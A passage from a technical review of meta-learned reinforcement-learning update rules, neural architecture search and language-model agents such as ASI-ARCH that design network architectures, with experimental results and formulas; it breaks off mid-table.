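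The hopping-robot results of Kirsch and colleagues fit this explanation. Their loss, which received no observations, trained the robot well, while RL² failed. But the two methods differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would run the same search twice, once with the observations and once without.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Oh and colleagues found that LPG did better on Atari when its search used more toy environments, but the added environments also differed in kind. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of number and kind in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*. They generated random grid worlds with different sizes, walls, objects and episode lengths, ran the LPG search on different numbers of them, and tested the resulting rules on four MinAtar games.

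Larger sets of random levels gave better rules overall, and the trend was statistically significant in three of the four games. The kind of level also mattered a great deal, as five grids that people had designed to involve chance and delayed rewards gave a better rule than 64 random grids. Random generation rarely produces a demanding level, such as a maze with a long detour to the reward.

To find demanding levels automatically, Jackson and colleagues used regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return an agent achieves. Simply picking levels with low returns would favour impossible ones, but an impossible level has no regret. The best possible return is usually unknown, so they trained a second agent on the same level with A2C and used its return instead:

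$$\text{regret}(\phi)=V_\phi(\text{A2C})-V_\phi(\eta)$$

Here φ is a level, and V is the expected return of an agent after training with either A2C or the learned rule η. If A2C's agent reaches 0.9 and the learned rule's agent reaches 0.4, the regret is 0.5. If both reach 0.9 or both reach 0, the regret is zero. High regret therefore identifies levels that a known algorithm can learn much better than the current rule can.

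One test ranked 10,000 new levels by their regret under a finished LPG rule, then ran new searches on sets of the highest-ranked levels. At every set size, the resulting rule did better on MinAtar than a rule found using the same number of random levels. The advantage shrank as the sets grew, because larger sets had to include lower-ranked levels.

GROOVE, the full method, selects levels throughout the search. It stores up to 4,000 levels with high regret. When an agent finishes training, the next agent is equally likely to get a stored level or a new random one. The underlying rule is still LPG, so comparing GROOVE with ordinary LPG isolates the effect of choosing levels this way.

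On unseen grids, ordinary LPG got less than 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE did. GROOVE's gain came from the difficult levels, since the two were about equal on the levels where they did best. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher mean score in 39 games and LPG in 17, and they tied on Montezuma's Revenge. Both scored below the best human-designed algorithms. The two were also compared on four ProcGen games, chosen because A2C could learn them. GROOVE did better on two, LPG did better on one, and they tied on the other, which is little evidence of an advantage there.

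Measuring regret against A2C also worked better than measuring it against a perfect policy. Jackson and colleagues suggest that comparison with a perfect policy selects artificially difficult levels, because it ignores the time an agent needs to learn. However, a level that A2C cannot learn never has high regret, so GROOVE trains on such levels only when it samples them at random. The method is therefore better suited to helping a learned rule match A2C than surpass it.

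Better selection also cannot add problems that the level generator never produces. DiscoRL's grid-world ablation showed that simple training tasks can make a rule much weaker, and Gaspard saw a similar limit with games generated by random neural networks. On four held-out games from the same generator, his rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, but it scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks. The generated games lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, whereas in Acrobot, one of the human-designed tasks, an agent has to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. His agents almost always failed at Acrobot after 500,000 training steps, though four out of five had learned to reach the goal by 4 million. Gaspard could not tell whether the remaining gap to DQN came from too narrow a range of games or too short a search.

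### Telling the rule how much training remains

People who tune training by hand often have an agent explore widely at first and less towards the end. LPG cannot adjust exploration this way because it does not receive the length of the training run. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, therefore gave it two more inputs, n/N and log N, where n is the number of steps taken and N is the total. After a million steps, n/N is 0.5 in a run of 2 million steps and 0.1 in a run of 10 million, so the rule can update the two agents differently.

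The new version, TA-LPG, needed a search that took account of the whole training run. Jackson and colleagues used evolution strategies and scored each copy of the rule by its agent's return at the end of training. They made the copies in pairs, changing the rule's parameters by opposite amounts. They tested both copies in a pair on the same level and recorded only which did better, so levels with large rewards did not dominate the search.

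When they used meta-gradients instead, final returns were lower at every training length, and the agents showed no consistent sign of adapting to N. This fits the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found in learning-rate schedules. Adding an input is therefore not enough if the search cannot learn to use it.

On held-out grids, TA-LPG ended with higher returns than LPG at every run length tested. Both rules were trained with evolution strategies, so the gap did not come from a difference in training method. On a grid with sparse rewards, TA-LPG reached its best performance in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. In longer runs, TA-LPG's agents kept exploring for longer. They usually had lower returns than agents on shorter schedules at the same step, but finished with higher returns. Giving LPG an ordinary learning-rate schedule made no significant difference.

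Jackson and colleagues also added n/N to LPO, the learned version of PPO's drift function. Their search used only one game, miniature Space Invaders, with runs of 10 million steps. The resulting rule, TA-LPO, beat both LPO and PPO on a wide range of MinAtar games and simulated robots, even though the robots trained for 50 million steps. These results come from three seeds per task. TA-LPO encourages exploration early in training and discourages it by the end. It also shifts from resisting large cuts in the probability of apparently bad moves to resisting large increases for apparently good ones.

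Time-aware rules require someone to set the length of training, N, in advance. If a researcher later extends a run, the agent has already gone through its cautious final phase.

DiscoRL does not receive N, but its LSTM keeps a memory throughout training and could in principle track elapsed time. Luo tested how much later changes to this memory matter in a large version of Catch. Freezing the memory after 400 of 20,000 updates lowered the final score only from 0.974 to 0.951, while resetting it after every update lowered the score to 0.790. In this game, therefore, most of the memory's benefit came from information gathered in the first 2% of training and did not depend on tracking time until the end.

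### Disco103 with small agents and short runs

Gaspard also tested the released Disco103 rule against DQN on six tasks. He trained five agents per task with each method, for 4 million steps each. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| LunarLander | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
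| Qbert | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

DQN had the higher mean on four tasks and Disco103 on two. The difference on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents, so it could easily be due to chance.

The Breakout result is the most informative. Disco103's agents scored only 1.55, barely more than the 1.42 that Gaspard got with an untrained rule. The low score cannot be due to an unfamiliar game, because all four Atari games were among the 103 environments in Disco103's search.

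Unlike DeepMind's agents, his received 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of images, and their networks had only two layers of 64 units. Disco103 also requires many more outputs from an agent than DQN does, so a small network may handicap it more. Even if a step means the same in both studies, his runs were only a fifth as long as the shortest agent lifetime in DeepMind's search. On Qbert, Disco103's mean rose from 327 at 500,000 steps to 874 at 4 million, so longer runs could change the ranking on other tasks too.

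Gaspard trained the Disco103 agents with a learning rate of 0.01, about 33 times the 0.0003 that Luo says the released configuration uses. The final evaluation also favoured DQN. DQN's agents always took the move with the highest value, while Disco103's agents sampled moves from their policies and so sometimes made moves they rated poorly.

Gaspard tested smaller agents and shorter runs, so his result does not contradict the success that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) report with larger agents and more training data. His result comes from a single-author preprint and is preliminary, but it is good evidence that replacing DQN with Disco103 won't necessarily improve performance on a small task.

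### Learning rates and other settings

An update rule and its learning rate together determine how far an agent's parameters move, so a good rule can fail with the wrong rate. Luo compared two rates for Disco103 in the large version of Catch. Agents approached their final score after about 133,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, compared with about 500,000 at 0.0003, but the final score was slightly lower at the higher rate (0.974 compared with 0.995). This makes it less certain that a rate of 0.01 hurt Gaspard's agents, although a rate that works in Catch may not work elsewhere.

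Disco103 did much worse when Luo tried it on the full Atari game Pong. None of his 30 agents improved by even two points over its untrained performance. After a million steps, the first layer of the network output only zeros on all 18 test observations. Units in this layer output zero when their input is negative, and then pass back no gradient, so they can stop learning. Updates that are too large often cause this, but Luo did not establish the cause here. Pong was one of the games used in the search that produced Disco103, so an unfamiliar task cannot explain this failure either.

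A small change in the code had a large effect in one comparison. Luo tested two versions of Retrace, the human-designed part of the rule. Their weights were offset by one time step. In the large version of Catch, Disco103 trailed A2C by 0.39 with one and by 0.02 with the other. Seven other comparisons showed no clear difference. Anyone who reimplements a learned rule therefore needs to reproduce its surrounding code exactly, even if most tests would not reveal an error.

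The result also depends on the competing algorithm's settings. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch halfway through training, Disco103's average score afterwards was 0.52 higher than DQN's. But DQN was still learning from a store of up to 100,000 past steps, most of them from before the change. With a store the same size as Disco103's, DQN scored 0.09 higher. When Luo emptied the store at the change, DQN's lead grew to 0.32. Disco103's original advantage came from discarding old data faster, not from a better update rule.

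Learned optimisers, which replace Adam rather than the reinforcement learning rule, provide further evidence. Luo cites 2019 work by Metz and others on how sensitive these optimisers are to the training tasks and the length of training. Metz and others later trained VeLO, a more versatile learned optimiser published in 2022, using evolution, which can score complete training runs.

Luo also tested OPEN, one of the learned optimisers in the comparison by Goldie and colleagues, against Adam on miniature versions of Breakout and Freeway. He used five reward scales and eight seeds for each game. OPEN was not clearly better than Adam in any of the ten settings and was clearly worse in three, all with rewards multiplied by 10 or 100. The runs lasted 464,000 steps, compared with 10 million in the MinAtar tests of TA-LPO. They provide no evidence about long training or large models.

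### Problems that need more information

A learning rule that receives no observations has little basis for telling a new place from a familiar one. This matters in tasks such as DeepSea, a grid in which an agent finds the reward only by making a long series of correct moves. Luo gave each agent 12,000 attempts at three depths and compared the trained agents with players that always moved at random. The table shows the share of runs that reached the reward at least once.

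| Depth | Disco103 | A2C | DQN | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| 14 | 40% | 80% | 33% | 75% |
| 16 | 0% | 33% | 20% | 32% |

Disco103's agents found the reward less often than random players did, which suggests that training had narrowed their behaviour too soon. At depth 14, A2C found the reward at least once in 80% of runs, but its typical success rate at the end of training was still zero.

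DQN had similar trouble, so this weakness is not limited to learned rules. Human researchers have dealt with it by giving agents a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. LPG and DiscoRL do not receive the state, so they could do something similar only if the agent's predictions carried the necessary information. Jackson and colleagues (2024) write that restricting a rule makes the search more stable and efficient but may exclude truly new algorithms. They think learners with fewer hand-picked inputs may eventually work.

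Missing inputs can also prevent a search from finding algorithms that people already use. While developing GROOVE, Jackson and colleagues noted that LPG can represent A2C but not PPO. PPO needs both the old and current probabilities of a move, and LPG receives only the current one. LPO receives the ratio of the two, but it can change only one part of PPO.

DiscoRL also requires a finite list of actions, whereas a robot's joint can turn by any amount. This is because it uses separate predictions and targets for each action. The benchmarks on the project website all offer a list of separate moves, though the site reports success with very different action spaces. Gaspard also used the version of LunarLander with separate moves.

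This limit is specific to DiscoRL's design. LPO's inputs, the probability ratio and the advantage, also exist for continuous actions, so TA-LPO could go from a game with a few buttons to simulated robots. One way around the limit is to allow each joint only a few settings, but a robot with eight joints and five settings per joint has 5⁸ = 390,625 combined actions. Treating each joint as a separate choice would avoid this large number of combinations, though DiscoRL's search never trained agents of that kind.

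A literature search in October 2026 found no full replication of DiscoRL and no version for continuous actions. Luo reproduced the released rule's calculations in different software but did not repeat its discovery. Gaspard's small discovery run used different games.

Language models choose each word or word fragment from a finite list, so the restriction to discrete actions does not rule them out, but the list's size would be a problem. With 100,000 possible fragments and DiscoRL's 601-point value distribution for each, the value predictions alone would take about 60 million numbers for every fragment of text. A version for language models would need a more compact way to represent these predictions.

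## Neural architecture search and its baselines

Neural architecture search automates the layout of a network's layers, which people had designed for the networks trained by the update rules in the previous sections. Like any meta-search, it has a search space, a search strategy and a way of estimating performance. In the late 2010s, researchers credited the search strategy with most of the progress, but later experiments suggested that people had done much of the designing through the search space and the training recipe.

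### The repeated cell

Early searches were mostly for networks that classify images, which combine a few kinds of operation. A convolution slides a small filter across the image, pooling replaces each small patch with its largest or average value, and a skip connection passes its input on unchanged. The best human-designed networks repeated one pattern of such operations many times. In 2018, Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google therefore searched only for a small pattern, called a cell, and stacked copies of it to build the network.

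Suppose a cell receives the outputs of the two cells before it and computes two new nodes. Each new node takes two different earlier nodes, applies one of three operations (convolution, pooling or skip) to each, and adds the results. The first new node has only one possible pair of inputs and 3 × 3 = 9 ways to process them. The second can choose among three pairs, which gives 27 possibilities, so there are 9 × 27 = 243 possible cells. Most such search spaces use two kinds of cell, a normal one and one that shrinks the image, which gives 243² = 59,049 possible networks. If a network of 20 cells could have a different cell in every position, there would be 243²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible networks.

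A widely used search space, introduced with the DARTS method, has four new nodes and seven operations. The same calculation gives 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 × 7⁸, or about 10⁹ cells, and about 10¹⁸ pairs of cells. A cell found on small images usually works on large ones if people stack more copies of it, so the search can use small images. But people still decide how many cells to stack, how wide to make them, how to connect them and which operations to allow.

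### Reinforcement learning and evolution

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern field. Its search predated cell-based methods and described a whole network as a list of choices. For each layer, a recurrent network called the controller chose the filter height, filter width and number of filters, from four options each, and which earlier layers to take as inputs. For 15 layers, this allows 64¹⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵, or about 5 × 10⁵⁸, networks.

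The software trained each proposed network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images kept aside for validation. The cube of that accuracy was the reward R. The controller learned by the policy-gradient method, with each architectural choice a_t treated as a move in a game:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t}\nabla\log P(a_t\,|\,a_{1:t-1})\,(R_k-b)$$

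Here m is the number of networks in a batch and b is a running average of earlier rewards. If b is 0.73 and a new network reaches 93% accuracy, its reward is 0.93³ = 0.80. This is above b, so the controller makes every choice in that network slightly more likely. The reward does not directly show which choices helped, so the search needs a great many networks.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate networks on CIFAR-10, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The best one had a test error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. A comparable human-designed network, DenseNet, had 3.74%, a difference of nine images in the 10,000-image test set. Another version of DenseNet had 3.46%. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* reports that the work took two weeks, which would be 11,200 GPU-days.

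The controller also designed a recurrent cell for predicting the next word in Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. Results are measured in perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The new cell reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. Soon afterwards, researchers reached 57.3 with an ordinary LSTM, an older recurrent cell, by training it with better protection against memorising the data.

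*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) replaced the controller with a population of networks, evolved in the same way that AutoML-Zero later evolved programs. In a controlled comparison, evolution was simpler than reinforcement learning, found good designs somewhat faster, and reached the same final quality. The search took 3,150 GPU-days and produced AmoebaNet-A, the first evolved network to beat human designs on ImageNet.

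### The continuous relaxation of DARTS

Most of that cost came from training thousands of networks separately. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, trained a single large network that contained all the options. Each connection between two nodes applies every candidate operation and mixes the outputs:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o\in\mathcal O}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'\in\mathcal O}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\;o(x)$$

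The set of operations is 𝒪, and each connection has its own numbers α, one per operation, which a softmax turns into weights. If α is 1 for convolution, 0.5 for pooling and 0 for skip, the weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The connection outputs the sum of the three operations' results, each multiplied by its weight. Because the weights vary continuously, instead of each operation being either present or absent, the search can use gradients.

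DARTS alternates between two updates. One changes the network's weights w to reduce the loss on training data. The other changes α to reduce the loss on validation data, by following

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w-\xi\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\;\alpha\big)$$

This is a meta-gradient through one training step of size ξ. Setting ξ to zero leaves out the effect of α on the weights, which saves time but gives worse cells (an error of 3.00% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76%). At the end of the search, each node keeps its two strongest incoming connections, with the strongest operation on each. The software then discards the learned weights and trains the resulting network from scratch.

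DARTS took 4 GPU-days to find a cell with 2.76% error, plus one more to choose among four runs. The best evolved network had a slightly lower error, 2.55%, but finding it took more than 500 times as many GPU-days.

The final step can delete operations that the mixed network relied on. In the example above, those operations produced nearly half of the connection's output. The mixed network also needs memory for every operation at once, so Liu and colleagues searched with 8 cells and built the final network with 20. DARTS tends to choose too many skip connections. One explanation is that they help gradients pass through the large mixed network, which raises their α even where the finished network would do better with a convolution. A later variant removes each operation from the mixed network in turn and keeps the one whose removal lowers accuracy most.

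### Cheap scores and wrong rankings

A search usually only has to rank its candidates correctly, not measure their exact accuracy, but common shortcuts can get the ranking wrong.

Short training is the simplest way to estimate how well an architecture will perform, but the rankings it gives can change with longer training. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran DARTS four times and retrained the four resulting cells on CIFAR-10. The cell from the fourth run ranked first after 100 epochs but last after 600, when the cell that had been third ranked first.

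Weight sharing avoids training candidates separately. One large network, the supernet, contains every candidate, and each candidate uses a subset of its weights. With 20 connections and eight operations on each, the supernet holds 160 sets of weights but covers 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. ENAS, a 2018 method, combined this idea with a controller like Zoph and Le's and needed about half a GPU-day per search. However, the shared weights are a compromise among all the candidates, so a design that performs well with them can outrank one that would be better if both were trained separately. The 2023 survey cites studies for and against the reliability of these rankings, and describes their reliability in a given case as hard to predict.

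Predictors estimate an architecture's accuracy without fully training it. Some learn from the architectures tested so far and are least reliable for designs unlike those. In Bayesian optimisation, such a predictor also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the search tries designs that seem likely either to perform well or to provide useful information. Zero-cost proxies are faster still, scoring an untrained network in a few seconds, often from one small batch of data. Some use no data, so they would rank the same networks in the same order for photographs and for heart recordings, even if the two tasks need different designs.

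### Random search in the same space

Even a simple search can succeed in a search space that people have already filled with good designs. Researchers compared their methods with random search, but often tested only a few random designs. Liu and colleagues tested 8 random cells on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10, and the ENAS paper tested one.

Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same search space and final training recipe as DARTS, and roughly the same compute. One version used early stopping, training each random cell for one epoch and then repeatedly giving the best quarter four times as much training. This let it try over 300 cells on Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10. The other version trained shared weights on random cells, then used those weights to score thousands more.

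| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, run again by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% | 2 and 10 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% | 1.25 and 9.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% | 2 and 9 |
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% | 2 and 4 |

Random search with shared weights matched or beat DARTS, a leading method, on text and came close to it on images. But with new random seeds, its perplexity worsened from 55.5 to 56.5, and its error on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% over six searches, slightly worse than that of DARTS. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned their version through several rounds. Because results vary between searches, the published results for other methods are hard to trust, since most came from one search. Of 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences in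 2018 and 2019, none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with an even weaker baseline, random sampling, which picks architectures without testing them and so measures the average quality of the search space. For each method and each of five image datasets, they trained eight searched and eight random architectures using the same procedure. The searched architectures were worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, they ranged from 0.48% worse to 0.74% better. Only PDARTS did better than random sampling on all five datasets.

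The DARTS search space explains much of this. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from it, whose accuracies averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The best was therefore only about half a percentage point above the average, and a more sophisticated search could not have gained much more. Replacing the operations with deliberately less efficient ones lowered the average by only 0.18 points.

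Changing the training recipe made a larger difference. For eight random architectures, accuracy rose by over 3 points between the simplest recipe and the fullest one, which added altered copies of the images, longer training and other techniques. The fullest recipe also widened the networks, so not all of the gain came from training. The best of the eight reached 98.15% with this recipe, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

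The ranking of architectures also depended on the random seed. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs changed order. Changing the number of cells altered the ranking by a similar amount, which matters for methods such as DARTS that search with 8 cells and build the final network with 20.

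In these experiments, people had done most of the designing by choosing the overall structure, a list of good operations and a strong training recipe. The search then picked one of many nearly equal options. Search may still be useful elsewhere. A random search with 300 trials has a 95% chance of finding something in the top 1% of any space, but in a wide space the top 1% may still be poor. In a space like AutoML-Zero's, where good programs are extremely rare, random search would be hopeless.

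### Shared benchmarks and wider spaces

Some researchers responded by making comparisons fairer and reducing the computation they require. NAS-Bench-101 (2019) is a table of results for all 423,624 architectures in a small cell-based search space. A researcher can test a search method by looking up each result instead of training the network, and can repeat the search hundreds of times to average out luck. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing every method with random search and random sampling, and scoring candidates the same way in all three.

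Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* that the tables also kept research within the same narrow setting, since most of them cover cells for image classification. NAS-Bench-360 broadened the tests to ten tasks, including protein structure, heart recordings and fluid flow. In the results that Jeong and colleagues collect, expert designs beat a DARTS-type search on seven of the ten. The search did better on the other three, including images projected onto a sphere, where its error was 48% compared with 67% for the expert design. It also beat a standard image network, Wide ResNet, on seven tasks. Architecture search can therefore help someone with an unusual problem and no specialist to consult, but it has not made specialists unnecessary.

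Wider search spaces leave more of the design to the search. One such space, einspace, uses a grammar, a set of rules for building networks from smaller parts. An evolutionary search in this space started from Wide ResNet and improved on it on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three, the search produced networks that did worse than Wide ResNet, especially at detecting cosmic rays in telescope images. A wider space contains better designs, but also many more that do well in validation and poorly on the test data. Jeong and colleagues had a language model build a separate space for each task, so that people don't have to define one by hand.

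### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

Most language models use the Transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017. It alternates between attention layers, in which each word draws information from other words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le used evolutionary search to look for a better version. They warm-started the search by including the Transformer in the initial population, and scored candidates directly on English–German translation. To limit the computation this required, they trained every candidate briefly and continued training only those that did well enough.

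The result, the Evolved Transformer, added convolutions, parallel branches and gates that control how much of a signal passes through. It matched the quality of the large version of the original Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters. Google built its 2020 chatbot Meena from Evolved Transformer blocks, but most of the large language models that followed kept the original Transformer's simpler layout.

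In 2021, So and colleagues found the Primer architecture by searching at a lower level. They evolved the program that defines a Transformer, so the search could rearrange basic mathematical operations. Two changes produced most of the gain. Primer squares the output of the usual activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It also adds a short convolution inside attention to blend each word's signals with those of its immediate neighbours before the words are compared.

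The team that ran the search reported that, at 500 million parameters, Primer matched the quality of the original T5 architecture with a quarter of the training compute. They also reported that, at 1.9 billion parameters, it needed a third of the compute of a standard Transformer to do equally well on tasks after seeing one example. Savings measured against an older design shrink when the comparison is with its improved successors.

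Later developers adopted part of Primer. NVIDIA used the squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 models of 2024, while many other developers preferred SwiGLU, a gated activation that a person had proposed in 2020. Primer's convolution did not become a standard part of attention. The squared ReLU and the convolution are both short, readable formulas, so developers could adopt one without the other.

### Searching for faster language models

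Training a modern language model costs too much to repeat thousands of times in a search. Recent searches therefore tend to modify an existing model or test small ones, and the goal is a design that runs faster without losing quality. *LiteTransformerSearch* (2022), an early example, varied the size of each layer in small GPT-style models and scored them without training them. In one set of tests, its models matched the perplexity of designs with identical layers while responding 30.5% faster and using 27.0% less memory on average.

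Attention is often the main target of architecture search. For each new word, an attention layer uses stored information about every earlier word, and this store, called the cache, grows with the length of the text. Alternatives such as linear attention and Mamba layers compress this information into a memory of fixed size. They run faster on long texts but can lose details, so many models now mix both types. If each of 28 layers can be one of two types, there are 2²⁸, or about 270 million, possible combinations.

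STAR, a search method the company Liquid AI introduced in 2024, encodes each architecture as a string of numbers that specify the type of each layer and how the layers connect, and evolves a population of these strings. The search scores small trained models on quality, parameter count and cache size. Liquid AI reported caches up to 90% smaller than those of Transformers of similar quality. For LFM2, a family of models released in 2025 to run on phones and laptops, the company scored candidates on more than 50 tests of ability instead of perplexity alone, and measured speed and memory on an actual phone processor instead of estimating them from cache size. In the resulting design, 10 of the 16 layers are short convolutions and the other 6 use attention.

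NVIDIA researchers instead started from a trained Transformer in *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Their method, PostNAS, freezes the Transformer's feed-forward layers, so only the attention layers need new training. It first builds a supernet in which every layer can use either full or linear attention, and searches for the few positions where full attention matters most. The researchers then compared existing kinds of linear attention, designed an improved one by hand, and ran an automated search on the intended hardware to choose its dimensions. NVIDIA released the resulting models and claims that the 2-billion-parameter version matches the accuracy of similar-sized Transformers and generates text up to 53.6 times as fast on very long inputs. These results therefore depend on human design as well as automated search.

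Another NVIDIA method, Puzzle, treats the problem as a budget. For every layer l of a trained model, it prepares several alternatives a, such as smaller versions, and gives each a quality score s and a cost c. It then solves

$$\max_x\sum_{l,a}s_{l,a}\,x_{l,a}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x_{l,a}=1,\qquad \sum_{l,a}c_{l,a}\,x_{l,a}\le B$$

where x is 1 for the chosen alternative in each layer and 0 for the rest, and B is the limit on time or memory. Suppose two layers take 10 milliseconds each and the limit is 15. If halving the first layer costs 0.02 in quality and halving the second costs 0.10, Puzzle halves the first. Standard software can solve this exactly for a whole model, without training each combination. The shortcut assumes that the scores add up. If two layers do the same job, removing either may be harmless while removing both is not, and the sum would miss this.

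Puzzle has produced several released models, including Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B in 2025, a smaller version of a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) applies Puzzle to Nemotron-3-Super, which combines Mamba, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each word. The search determined how much to cut from each of these layers. NVIDIA's researchers shrank all the Mamba layers by the same amount, because the software that runs the model could not handle varying sizes, and did not shrink the attention layers, because their cache was already small. *LLMForge* (2026) also takes hardware into account in its search, for language models that run on small devices.

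## Language models that design architectures

A language model can write a whole network as program code instead of choosing from a fixed set of operations, so a candidate can be almost any program that runs. The model can also draw on what people have published, as in the searches for update rules.

Free code can also fail in ways that a fixed menu rules out. The program may crash, or the model may repeat an old design under a new name. A candidate can score well without being a better network. For example, if a coding mistake gives a network that predicts the next word information from later words, the network can copy the answer, and the search will then build on the mistake.

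### How ASI-ARCH works

ASI-ARCH is a research agent, a language-model system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to look for better forms of linear attention.

The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed network whose fixed-size memory is a matrix S. For each word, a DeltaNet layer computes a key k of length 1 and a value v, and corrects what the memory returns for that key:

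$$S\leftarrow S+\beta\,(v-Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the new value and the stored one, much like the error in temporal-difference learning. If β is 0.5 and the memory returns 0.2 for a key whose new value is 1, it will return 0.6 for that key next time.

At each step, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 received the code of one of the ten best designs so far, along with four designs ranked between 11th and 50th. They rewrote the layer, the only part of the human-designed network they could modify, and explained the change. They could write its code freely as long as the layer kept DeltaNet's inputs, outputs and main dimensions, and its computation grew more slowly than the square of the text's length.

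The software then compared the explanation with the five most similar earlier ones, and a language model rejected proposals that differed only superficially. Another check looked for faulty code and for information leaking from later words. The software trained each design that passed both checks as a 20-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens (words or word fragments). If training crashed, a debugging agent received the error log and tried to fix the code.

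After each run, o3 compared the results with those of closely related designs to work out which component had caused the difference. The system stored this analysis for later proposals. It also used the weaknesses o3 had identified to search a library of about 150 notes on some 100 papers about linear attention, and passed on the three most relevant notes.

The score that decided which designs became parents had three equal parts:

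$$\text{Fitness}=\tfrac13\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}})+\sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}})+J\big],\qquad J=\frac{s-1}{9}$$

The function σ turns each improvement over DeltaNet into a number between 0 and 1, and levels off so that no single measurement dominates. The last term, J, is based on a mark s from 1 to 10 that a language model gives the design for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. A mark of 7 gives J = 0.67, and if the other two terms are 0.9 and 0.8, the fitness is 0.79.

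After about 900 experiments, further improvements in loss and benchmark scores barely changed the first two terms, so the judge's mark had more influence. The marks kept rising until the end. Xu and colleagues designed the score this way so that the search would favour more refined and varied designs. But the marks may also have risen because the search increasingly produced designs that matched the judge's preferences, and the marks alone aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

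To guard against leaks, the system discarded any network whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. This rule would also discard a real improvement of that size, and it could miss a small leak. The strictest check changes later words and confirms that the network's signals for earlier words stay the same. It was run only when designs were retrained at 340 million parameters, so a leaky design could have become a parent during the small-scale search.

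### From 1,773 experiments to 105 designs

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 small-scale experiments, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 830 GPU-days. About three-quarters of the candidates (1,350) beat the DeltaNet baseline and passed the filters, so beating DeltaNet is weak evidence of a discovery. Each small model was also tested on only 500 questions per benchmark, so its average score across seven benchmarks has a standard error of about 0.8 points from chance alone.

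Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. In the published results, the 105 designs have average scores between 42.37 and 44.58. The two baselines, DeltaNet and its human-designed successor Gated DeltaNet, have average scores of 41.16 and 42.10. Some of the designs share a name and are similar, so there are fewer than 105 separate ideas.

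The 340-million-parameter models trained on about 3 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. So this test favours designs that learn quickly at the start. Rankings also changed with size. HyenaMAFR had the best benchmark average at 20 million parameters, where it led Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points, but its lead fell to 1.28 points at 340 million. The best design at 340 million led Gated DeltaNet by 2.48 points, up from 0.43 at 20 million.

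The paper's title and claims changed between versions. It first appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, which reported 106 designs and presented ASI-ARCH as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. It also called the steady growth in discoveries a scaling law for scientific discovery. The current version drops the claims about superintelligence and a scaling law, but still emphasises that discoveries grew almost linearly with the number of experiments. This means that the success rate stayed about the same, so the growing store of lessons did not raise it.

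### Do the gains hold up at 1.3 billion parameters?

Five designs went on to the largest test, with 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better). The last row is the average of the five designs' published results.

| Model | 8 benchmarks used in the search | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
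| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
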